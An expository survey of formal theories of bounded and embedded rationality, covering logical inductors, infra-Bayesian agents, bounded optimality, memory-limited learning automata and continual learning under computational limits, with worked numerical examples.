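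A *trader* is a program that reads the history of prices each day and issues orders to buy and sell. Its running time on day $n$ can grow no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. The trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that is logically compatible with the sentences proven so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values have a fixed lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible loss stops growing on the day the proof appears, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

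Many properties follow from this one condition, usually by the same argument. If the prices lacked a given property, someone could write a trader that profits from its absence.

- **Convergence.** The price of every sentence settles down. Otherwise a trader could keep buying when it is low and selling when it is high.
- **Coherence in the limit.** The final prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0.
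- **Outpacing proof.** If an efficient program generates a list of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1, even if its proof will not appear for ages. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's formulas before he could prove them.
- **Statistical patterns.** If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

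In the coin example, the Bayesian agent lacked the statistical property. Suppose we replace the flips with unpredictable binary digits of π. If the price of "the next digit is 1" stayed near 60 cents, a trader could sell shares and gain about 10 cents on each, on average. If it stayed near 40 cents, a trader could buy shares for the same average gain. The price therefore has to approach 50 cents, even though each trader only notices one persistent mistake and neither has a correct account of the digits.

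Logical inductors can also price sentences about themselves. Take the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". At any lower price it is true and traders should buy, while at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells there is one at which it does neither. The inductor's price for such sentences converges to 50 cents. (Reflective oracles escape similar paradoxes by answering at random.)

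Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day $n$ it uses the first $n$ traders and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, however the open questions turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The combined trader's gains therefore total less than a dollar. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

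This algorithm is computable, unlike AIXI, but it needs computing resources that grow forever, because every day it simulates more traders and then finds the prices by brute force. Its user also cannot work out how long to wait for good beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. Such a function would provide a general method for deciding whether any sentence has a proof, and no such method exists.

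*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory offers neither upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can achieve nor usable estimates of how much computation a task will take. This gap is serious because a market could post absurd prices for the first trillion days and still satisfy the criterion, provided its later prices were reasonable. The inventors concede that their algorithm is impractical. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), defends it as an ideal to which designers can relate their shortcuts. The construction does establish that one computable reasoner can have all these properties at once, which was far from obvious, but it gives little help to someone deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation.

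### Judging hypotheses by the rewards they promise

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), the natural extension, which is to choose actions by expected utility using the inductor's prices as probabilities, fails because such an agent has trouble judging what would happen if it took an action it is not going to take. The paper's own theory avoids this question by considering only rewards that the agent actually receives.

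The agent faces a series of decisions. In round $t$ it picks one of finitely many options, announces an estimate $\alpha_t$ of the reward it will get, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* $h$ is a program that recommends an option in each round and attaches its own estimate $h_t$, called its *promise*. It need not describe the world at all. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. One is that it does not overestimate its rewards in the long run:

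$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

The other concerns any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may go on rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations in some set of rounds $M$, and the record of those tests,

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

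Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known sum $x_t$ or a ticket that pays a dollar if some remote binary digit of π is 1. The hypothesis "take the known sum", with a promise of $x_t$, always earns that much, so the agent can estimate less than $x_t$ only finitely often. The hypothesis "take the ticket", with a promise of 49 cents, earns about 50 cents per test, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it either. The same holds for any promise below 50 cents. In the limit, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least the larger of 50 cents and $x_t$. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much. If it cannot predict the digits, the only way to do this is to take the ticket when $x_t$ is below 50 cents and the known sum when $x_t$ is above.

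An auction produces such an agent. The agent keeps an account for each hypothesis and treats the hypothesis's promised reward as a bid, capped at the account's balance. It follows the highest bidder, subtracts the bid from that account, and adds the reward it receives. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. The agent also pays every hypothesis a small allowance, for instance $1/(n i^2)$ dollars to hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. These allowances shrink towards zero, but each hypothesis's total grows without limit, so it can always earn another test.

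This takes much less computation than logical induction. If every hypothesis runs within a certain time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The agent can't run within the same limit, because some hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never test that hypothesis and so would have no grounds for rejecting it. To cover infinitely many hypotheses, the agent also has to keep adding accounts forever, which takes ever more memory.

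One objection is that the standard is too weak. Researchers who study *bandit problems*, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, usually require average regret to shrink to zero. In one example, option A pays 50 cents, while option B pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A, and its regret is 50 cents in every round because B would have paid a dollar. An agent can bring its average regret down to zero if it can randomize in a way its environment cannot predict.

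Oesterheld and colleagues reply that an agent with lower regret can earn less when the environment responds to how the agent chooses. In their example, an agent takes option 1 with probability $p$. Option 1 is worth $1/4 + p/2$, and option 2 is always worth $p/4$ more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since option 2 would have been worth 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25. The example is a good argument against requiring low regret everywhere. Dropping that requirement also loses little in more ordinary settings, because the theory's agents learn to earn at least the average reward of any option with random payoffs, as long as a hypothesis can compute that average efficiently.

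A harder problem is that the agent has to keep testing its hypotheses. Its standard is also *myopic*, meaning that only the reward in the current round counts. This suits a gambler who faces one bet after another, but not an agent that a single bad test could destroy. The guarantees also don't cover early rounds, so an agent that satisfies the theory may bet badly on π at first. Oesterheld and colleagues answer that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on every possible problem, so they settle for what an agent learns in the limit. That is a fair answer about computing, but it doesn't reduce the risk from testing.

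### Infra-Bayesianism

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed from 2020, offers a guarantee that can hold from the first step. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a way to solve the problem of non-realizability using *imprecise probability*, the branch of statistics that represents uncertainty by sets of distributions. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. The agent does not say which members of the set are likelier. Economists call uncertainty of this kind, to which a person cannot attach probabilities, *Knightian*. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

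$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in \Psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[f],$$

where $\Psi$ is the credal set and $f$ is the total reward.

In the coin example, the agent can replace its two hypotheses with the set of all probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. When the bookmaker offers tickets on heads and tails at 55 cents each, the agent reasons that either ticket might be worth only 40 cents, and it declines both. It no longer loses money, and it didn't need to identify the coin as fair. But it also declines a ticket on heads at 45 cents, which would earn it 5 cents on average.

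The set must still contain the truth, but a set is much easier to get right than a single distribution. For example, the statement "Heads comes up between 40 and 60 percent of the time, and anything may happen elsewhere" is true of a world with a fair coin and takes very little memory to store. An agent like Emmy could store a true partial description of her world, even though she could never store a complete one.

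An infra-Bayesian agent can also put ordinary prior probabilities on several credal sets. This is the usual answer to the complaint that planning for the worst case is absurd because, for example, nobody chooses a career based on how it would go if a meteor struck tomorrow. If the agent puts the meteor strike in a separate hypothesis with a tiny prior, the strike barely affects most decisions, because the agent plans for the worst only within each hypothesis. This works as long as the sets are chosen sensibly. If a set is too narrow, it excludes the truth and the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too wide, the agent may learn nothing. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) describes the extreme case of a set that contains every possible prior. No finite amount of data can overturn the most extreme of these priors, so the posterior probabilities still range from 0 to 1.

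#### Updating on evidence

An agent that plans for the worst case can easily work against its own plans. Before an observation, one distribution may be the worst, and after it another, so the agent abandons a plan that it still had every reason to follow. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping a record of the value at stake in the possibilities that the observation has ruled out. Each member of a hypothesis is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, which values a reward function $f$ at

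$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a scale factor. The offset $b$ starts at zero and increases with each observation by the reward the agent expected in the cases that did not happen.

For example, suppose a light may turn red or green, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Distribution $\mu$ gives red a probability of 0.25 and an expected reward of 0.8 if the light is green, while distribution $\nu$ gives red a probability of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.2 if it is green. The light turns red. If $x$ and $y$ are the rewards that $\mu$ and $\nu$ now predict, the two valuations are

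$$0.25x + 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5y + 0.1.$$

The first is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 0.6, so the agent should keep planning for $\nu$, as it would have planned before it saw the light. If it had discarded the green case, it would have compared $x$ with $y$ directly and might have switched to $\mu$. The agent then rescales the values. When each hypothesis has only one member, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

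#### A working agent

For several years infra-Bayesianism existed mainly as theory. Aryal and colleagues then built what they describe as the first reinforcement learning agent based on it, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In one test the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. It knows that arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, but something it doesn't understand resets both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls arm 2, because the worst case is 0.4 for that arm and 0.3 for arm 1. At worst, it loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while a Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 could lose 0.5. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent also never learns in this test, and would stay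 with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept paying more.

Another test does involve learning, because the agent has to find out which of two arms pays out with a probability of 0.7 and which with a probability of 0.3. In a "risky" world, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent treats its uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky as Knightian and uses an ordinary prior for the rest.

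| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A cautious agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a very bad prior, does no better than one with a good prior, and incurs about a hundred times as much regret in worlds that are mostly safe. The test also provides less evidence about non-realizability than it seems to, because the Bayesian agent's hypotheses included the risky world but the agent gave it too little weight.

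Infra-Bayesian agents can also handle environments that respond to their policy. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take a closed box alone or take an open box as well. A predictor puts money in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the closed box holds either 10 dollars or nothing, and the open box holds 1 dollar. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, taking only the closed box earns 9 dollars on average, and taking both earns 2. Their agent follows the best policy, taking only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the result concerns its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

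The general theory puts no limit on how much the agent can compute. A hypothesis can be an infinite set, and the agent has to find its worst member for every policy. Aryal and colleagues make this manageable by storing only the corners of each set, which works for the small problems they study, but their agent's regret can still grow in proportion to time. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, obtains stronger results by measuring regret against a different standard. In her setting, each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent does not know, and an adversary picks a distribution from it in every round. She compares the agent's performance with the most an agent could guarantee itself if it knew the sets, and proves upper bounds on this regret for certain classes of hypotheses. An agent can therefore learn which partial description of its world is true. However, low regret by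 this standard means only that the agent does about as well as one that knows the sets and plans for the worst case.

#### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

A basic infra-Bayesian agent is still dualistic, but Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes the boundary between agent and world. Its hypotheses describe the state of the physical world together with the outputs of computer programs, including the agent's own. The theory derives from such a hypothesis which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from that program would have meant a different physical state. For example, a calculator that displays 42 when asked for 17 + 25 is running an addition, but a sign painted with "42" is not.

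The agent locates itself by working out where, if anywhere, the world runs the agent's program, and its decision is that program's output. It needs no special channel for observations, and if the world contains several copies of it, it doesn't have to work out which one it is. Its utility depends on which programs the world runs and what they output.

This restricts what the agent can value in a strange way, because the mathematics works only if the agent never counts a program running as worse than it not running. If experiences are computations, the agent can prefer a pleasant experience to a painful one, but it cannot prefer that the painful one had never occurred. It seems more natural to take this as a sign that the formalism is wrong than as a discovery about physicalist agents, since many people think some suffering is worse than nothing. Although physicalism puts the agent inside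 its world, it does not limit how much the agent can remember or compute.

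## Writing the agent's limits into the problem

The theories so far offer little guidance for an agent with fixed memory and computing time. Another approach is to state the limit first and then look for the best agent that fits within it. A chess computer has a processor, some memory and a clock, and at least one of the programs it could run within those limits gets the best results. On this view, that program sets the standard, whether or not its moves resemble perfect play.

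### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, called this standard *bounded optimality*. They contrast it with *perfect rationality*, which requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every moment. No real machine can meet that requirement in a complicated environment, because it cannot work out the best action before the next observation arrives. Russell and Subramanian therefore choose among programs instead of actions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

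$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the finite set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in those environments. Time spent thinking lowers $V$ whenever the delay does harm.

A chess program could search every line to the end of the game and find the best move, but it would lose on time long before it finished. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian say they have not yet identified one.

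Choosing a whole program also avoids a regress. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should account for the time it spends deliberating on each decision, but working out how long to deliberate also takes time, and can be harder than the original decision. A program's score already accounts for the time it spends on such questions.

The best program can depend on the machine's speed. Suppose an agent must act at a random moment within the next ten seconds, and has three procedures for choosing an action. The quick one takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The slow procedure finishes in time in only 30 percent of cases, so it earns 0.21 on average. The medium one earns 0.25, and no combination of the three does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slow procedure earns 0.455 and the medium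 one only 0.375, so a designer who started from the best program for the fast machine would have the wrong one for the original machine.

This counts against the argument that a limited agent needs an unlimited ideal to approximate. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but had not proved, that designs derived from perfect rationality are poor starting points for bounded optimality. They had more success with small problems, such as a simulated mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives, at random intervals. For this machine, they could construct the best sequence of neural networks to run. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7 percent with no extra computing power.

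The mail sorter is an unusually easy case, because the designer already knows how long each network takes, how accurate it is, and how often letters arrive. For chess, nobody can search the set of programs. Bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists, but the designer has to find it, and may need far more computing power than the agent has.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for computation from the agent's payoff instead of capping computation. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe an agent that is asked whether a number is prime. It gains $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. If the penalty for computing time is large enough, the agent should pass on hard numbers, which is also a sensible response to Savage's puzzle about betting on remote digits of π. But the agent has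 to choose its program before it sees the number. Otherwise the best program for any prime is one that prints "prime" without testing the number.

### Learning with a few memory states

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them after each observation. An automaton with eight states can store three bits of information. Economists use such automata to study what a decision-maker with very little memory should learn.

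In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014), an agent must choose between two actions, and the better choice depends on a fact that never changes. A juror deciding whether a defendant is guilty is in roughly this position. Evidence arrives one piece at a time, and after each piece there is a small chance that the agent must decide. An agent with unlimited memory would count how often it had seen each kind of evidence, but this agent is a finite automaton and soon runs out of states to count with.

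As Halpern and colleagues explain, Wilson found that the best automaton arranges its states in a line, from the most confident in innocence to the most confident in guilt. It moves along the line only when it receives one of two kinds of evidence, the strongest for each side. Once it reaches either end, it is very slow to leave.

Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, works through a small example that shows why this reluctance helps. An agent repeatedly guesses which of two worlds it is in and never finds out whether it was right. Suppose it receives one of two signals before each guess, and each signal is twice as likely in its own world as in the other. With two memory states, the agent can do no better than guess the world favoured by the last signal, which is right two thirds of the time. With a third state between the other two, it can require more evidence before it switches.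 If it leaves an end state at every contrary signal, it is right about 71 percent of the time. If it leaves only rarely, it spends nearly all its time in the end states, where its guesses are most reliable, and its success rate approaches 80 percent. It can never reach 80 percent, because an agent that never left an end state would stop learning.

The same reluctance can make agents disagree. Suppose two jurors each have five memory states, numbered from 0 (innocent) to 4 (guilty). One starts in state 1 and the other in state 2, and the defendant is guilty. The early evidence happens to favour innocence, so both move down one state. When later evidence points to guilt, the juror now in state 1 climbs to state 4, but the juror now in state 0 probably stays there, so they reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. Wilson concludes that the best use of a small memory can produce confirmation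 bias and belief polarization, which psychologists usually regard as errors.

However, this depends on the world staying the same. Halpern and colleagues consider a world that switches between good and bad with a probability of 0.001 per step. A risky action gains 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state, while a safe action earns nothing and provides no evidence about the state. They did not find the best automaton for this problem, but they designed simple ones that also ignore weak signals and sometimes retry the risky action. These automata should not stay in their end states too long, because they have to respond when the world changes. In simulations, a five-state automaton earned more than 0.4 per step, compared with an average of at most 0.5 for an agent that always knew the state of the world.

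#### When a small memory is enough

Wilson's agent has to tell only two possible worlds apart. Leung lets the number of possible worlds, $N$, vary along with the number of memory states, $M$, and measures a problem's difficulty by the ratio $N/M$. He calls a world small when this ratio is low and big otherwise, so the same world can be small for one agent and big for another. Savage's distinction concerned whether a person could list the possibilities at all, whereas Leung's agent has a complete list but too little memory to use it well.

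With more than two possible worlds, the agent has to decide which to learn about. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, three signals that are each twice as likely in their own world as in either of the others, and three memory states. An agent that guesses according to the last signal is right half the time. But it could ignore the third world and use all its memory to distinguish the first two. It is then right almost 80 percent of the time in those two worlds and never right in the third, for an average of about 53 percent. Ignoring a world is better whenever each signal is less than three times as likely in its own world as in the others. With clearer signals, guessing according to the last signal is better.

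When memory is plentiful, the agent has no reason to ignore anything. Leung proves that for any given world, the smallest achievable loss compared with a perfect Bayesian learner satisfies

$$L_M^* < K r^{\lfloor (M-1)/N \rfloor},$$

where $K$ and $r$ are constants that depend on the world, $r$ is less than 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof uses an automaton shaped like a star, with one branch for each possible world. Evidence for a world moves the agent outwards along its branch, while contrary evidence only occasionally moves it back. Longer branches can record more evidence, so mistakes become rarer.

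This is a much better use of memory than storing recent observations. If there are ten kinds of signal, an agent needs a million memory states to remember the last six in order. The star records only which world the evidence favours and how strongly. Its design does not depend on the prior probabilities or the payoffs, but the designer has to know how likely each signal is in each world.

Leung also lets $N$ and $M$ grow together without limit. If memory grows sufficiently faster than the number of worlds, the agent's loss falls to zero. If the two grow in proportion, the agent almost never ends up guessing correctly, provided that the prior probability isn't concentrated on a small group of worlds and some technical conditions hold. Even an agent with a very large memory may therefore learn almost nothing useful if its world is correspondingly complex.

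That result is less bleak than it sounds, because it counts only exactly correct guesses. A weather forecaster wrong by one degree would score no better than one wrong by thirty. $N$ also counts only possibilities that call for different actions, and a vast world may contain few of those. The service station in Dong and colleagues' example has a complicated hidden reputation, yet an agent with one bit of memory could learn that fast service is the better choice. Leung's theory establishes that a limited agent can behave almost like a Bayesian when its memory is large compared with the number of distinctions that matter to its choices.

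### Average reward under a limit on computation

Most agents also affect what they observe, and they rarely have a list of possible worlds with known signals. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out a more general problem. *Continual learning* is learning that goes on for an agent's whole life. Researchers had usually judged it by separate abilities, such as remembering old tasks or picking up new ones quickly. Kumar and colleagues replace these with one objective:

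$$\max_\pi\; \lambda_\pi \quad \text{subject to a limit on computation per step,}$$

where $\lambda_\pi$ is again the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$. (If the average never settles, Kumar and colleagues count the lowest level it keeps returning to.)

Neural networks can lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Under the average-reward objective, forgetting does no harm if the agent never needs the skill again, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. A software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it and still do well on a year-long project that uses it.

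A long-run average is also unaffected by anything that happens in a finite period. An agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps and then performs well gets the same score as one that performs well from the start. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this rarely matters in continual learning, because when the world keeps changing, a slow learner loses reward after every change. But a disastrous start still doesn't lower the score of an agent that learns quickly afterwards, and an agent that could break down or run out of money might not survive long enough to reach its long-run average.

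#### How computation limits what an agent knows

Kumar and colleagues measure the information in the agent state, $U_t$, by its entropy, $\mathbb{H}(U_t)$, and define *information capacity* as an upper limit on that entropy. Even an agent that stores only the exact share of heads in a series of coin flips would eventually exceed any finite capacity, because the number of possible shares keeps growing, from 11 after 10 flips to 1,001 after 1,000.

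A limit on computation does not automatically limit capacity. An agent could save everything it ever saw on a huge disk and look up only a few items at each step. Kumar and colleagues argue that in practical designs the two limits nonetheless go together, and give three examples:

- With a single neural network, the computation needed for each prediction and update grows in proportion to the number of parameters.
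- A designer can divide the agent into many networks and run only one at a time, but the part that selects a network has to score all of them.
- An external memory can store a great deal, but searching it for relevant items takes longer as it grows.

These examples support a practical claim about common designs, but they don't prove it for every possible agent. Computation restricts memory less when the agent can search what it has stored more efficiently.

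Kumar and colleagues derive an exact connection between capacity and performance for an agent that makes predictions. They score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, and compare the agent with an ideal predictor that remembers everything. Part of the agent's error comes from information missing from its state, and the rest from failing to make the best use of the information it has. The agent can reduce its expected error by at most $\mathbb{H}(U_t)$ compared with a predictor that has observed nothing. An agent with one bit of memory can therefore improve its score by at most one bit per prediction, whatever algorithm it uses.

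### Forgetting and plasticity in a worked example

An agent with limited capacity can lose useful information either by discarding something it knew or by failing to take in something new. Kumar and colleagues call the second failure *implasticity*. They show how the two trade off with an agent that tracks a drifting number, such as the underlying level of a noisy price. The number $\theta_t$ follows an *AR(1) process*, which means that each value is a fraction of the last value plus a random change:

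$$\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\theta_t + V_{t+1}, \qquad Y_{t+1} = \theta_t + W_{t+1}.$$

The closer $\eta$ is to 1, the more slowly the number drifts. The agent never sees $\theta_t$ itself, only the observation $Y_{t+1}$, which includes random noise $W_{t+1}$. It keeps a single estimate $U_t$ and updates it by the *least mean squares* rule:

$$U_{t+1} = U_t + \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - U_t) + Q_{t+1}.$$

The *step size* $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves towards each observation. With a step size of 0.25, an observation of 14 moves an estimate of 10 to 11. The last term, $Q_{t+1}$, is the rounding error from storing the estimate with finite precision. Kumar and colleagues approximate this error by random noise.

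If we write $F_t$ for all observations after time $t$, the long-run error from missing information is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{I}(F_t;\, U_{t-1} \mid U_t, Y_t)}_{\text{forgetting}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{I}(F_t;\, Y_t \mid U_t)}_{\text{implasticity}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(A; B \mid C)$ is the *conditional mutual information*, the amount that $B$ reveals about $A$ to someone who already knows $C$. The first term measures the information about the future that was in the old estimate but is in neither the new estimate nor the latest observation. The second measures the information about the future in the latest observation that the agent left out of its new estimate. Losing information that doesn't help predict the future increases neither term.

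Without rounding, the forgetting term is zero. Anyone who knows the new estimate and the latest observation can solve the update rule for the old estimate, so nothing is lost. This works only because an exact real number can hold infinitely many digits. Once the agent has to round, a small step size protects old information but takes in too little of each new observation, while a large one does the reverse over most of its range. The best step size balances the two, and depends on how fast the number drifts. When the observation noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives these values:

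| $\eta$ | Steps until half of the current value fades | Best step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 7 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | about 14 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 0.25 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that the best step size does not depend on the agent's capacity. At that step size, an estimate without rounding would contain everything in the agent's history that helps predict the next observation. An agent with limited capacity can do no better than store an imprecise copy of that estimate, and the same step size gives it the best copy. An agent with a capacity of $b$ bits can predict $1 - 4^{-b}$ times as much of the variation in the next observation as an unlimited agent can. For $\eta = 0.95$, an unlimited agent can predict about 64 percent of the variation, an agent with two bits about 60 percent, and an agent with one bit about 48 percent.

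But the result depends on which limit one holds fixed. If the amount of rounding noise is fixed instead of the capacity, the best step size increases with the noise, because a larger step removes old rounding errors sooner. Two reasonable ways to describe the same agent's imprecise memory therefore imply different best step sizes.

The agent also has to find the right step size. A standard method for adjusting it during learning settles on the wrong value when capacity is limited. Kumar and colleagues correct the method, but the corrected method requires $\eta$, which the agent was supposed to do without. They also concede that they don't count the memory needed to store the step size and the other quantities used to adjust it, which is a serious omission for an agent with only a few bits.

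### Guarantees that depend on the agent's size

The tracking example is simple enough to solve exactly, but in most environments nobody can calculate how much reward the best limited agent would get. Dong and colleagues offer a guarantee for these cases. Their agent uses a form of *Q-learning*, an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. It treats its agent state as the situation, even though many histories may lead to the same state. It also gives high estimates to actions it has not tried enough, so it keeps exploring. Kumar and colleagues describe a simpler version that raises all its estimates slightly at every step, so a neglected action eventually has the highest estimate.

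Dong and colleagues bound the agent's regret against other policies. The time the agent takes to approach its eventual performance grows only polynomially with the complexity of its state representation and with the time needed to measure the average reward of the best policy it can represent. The number of states in the environment does not appear in the bound. Once the agent nears that performance, the reward it still loses per step is at most a constant times the *distortion*, which measures how much an action's value differs between histories that the agent cannot tell apart.

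This explains how an agent with one bit of memory can cope with a service station whose reputation it cannot see. It does not have to model the reputation, as long as lumping different reputations together does not distort the value of its actions too much. The world's complexity still matters indirectly. If customers took years to notice slow service, the agent would need years to measure what a policy earns. If small differences in history completely changed which action is best, the distortion might be so large that the guarantee would be useless. The bound still identifies which features of a large environment make learning hard for a small agent.

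### Are stated limits arbitrary?

Lewandowski and colleagues object that explicit constraints can be ad hoc and hard to incorporate, and may make agents harder to scale up. Each objection has some merit. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave their constraint open, because the scarce resource may be processing speed, memory, or communication between processors, depending on the technology. For most of their analysis they assume one processor with a fixed number of operations per step, and they expect the lessons to apply to other limits. Their own tracking example gives a reason to doubt this, since the best step size depends on whether one fixes the capacity or the noise.

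Information capacity is also hard to measure in a real system. Counting a neural network's parameters, for example, doesn't give the entropy of its state. The number of parameters and their precision set an upper limit on what the network can store, but Kumar and colleagues point out that large networks typically use only a fraction of this capacity to retain information from their data. Much of the rest helps with training. A small network often performs much better when it learns from a large network's outputs than from the original data, which suggests that the large network had more capacity than it needed to store what it learned.

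One objection to fixing a limit is that the designer may favour methods that work well only at that scale. If the designer instead keeps relaxing the limit while the environment stays the same, the agent may eventually become large enough to learn everything useful, and the limit will no longer matter. Kumar and colleagues answer the first objection by preferring methods that improve with more computing power. They have in mind environments so complex that more power always helps, but this is an assumption about the environment that the objective does not guarantee.

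The main reply is that real hardware imposes limits whether or not a theorist writes them down. Kumar and colleagues call the capacity constraint on a real system "physical and inevitable". For an engineer with a particular chip and deadline, the limits are already set, and bounded optimality describes that engineer's problem well. Russell and Subramanian also offer a way to make conclusions depend less on the exact machine. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well in every sufficiently complex environment as any other program does on the original machine. A design that meets this standard does not become obsolete with every small hardware improvement.

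This reply works for engineering but only partly for theory. Every agent's hardware limits it in some way, but that doesn't determine which limit a general theory of learning should include, or ensure that the limit will still matter as agents grow. To draw conclusions about every embedded agent, whatever its hardware, a theorist would need to derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its world.

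## Deriving the agent's limits from its place in the world

Lewandowski and colleagues derive the agent's limits from its place in the environment instead of its hardware. If the environment runs the agent, the agent takes up part of the environment's state, so it is smaller than the environment. This limit doesn't require choosing a number of bits or operations per step. Turning the idea into theorems requires an environment that can run any agent and a precise definition of the boundary between the agent and the rest of the environment.

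### A world that can run any agent

Their example of such an environment is the *Game of Life*, which the mathematician John Conway published in 1970. It takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

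The general construction starts with a state that assigns a symbol from a finite alphabet to each of infinitely many positions, and only finitely many positions are non-blank. A fixed rule computes the next state from the current one. A *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, fits this description. Its head has a finite number of internal states and moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The state of the whole machine consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the head's internal state.

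The environment also needs two properties. First, it has to be *computationally universal*, which means it can simulate any algorithm. The Game of Life is universal because some patterns of live cells behave like a Turing machine that can run any program. A large enough grid could therefore run any agent that a computer could run.

The other property is *uniform locality*. The next symbol at each position depends only on that position and a finite set of others, and the same rule applies everywhere. Locality makes it possible to draw a boundary around a finite region and examine what crosses it. Otherwise, the computation that makes up an agent might be spread across the whole world. Lewandowski and colleagues call an environment with both properties *universal-local*.

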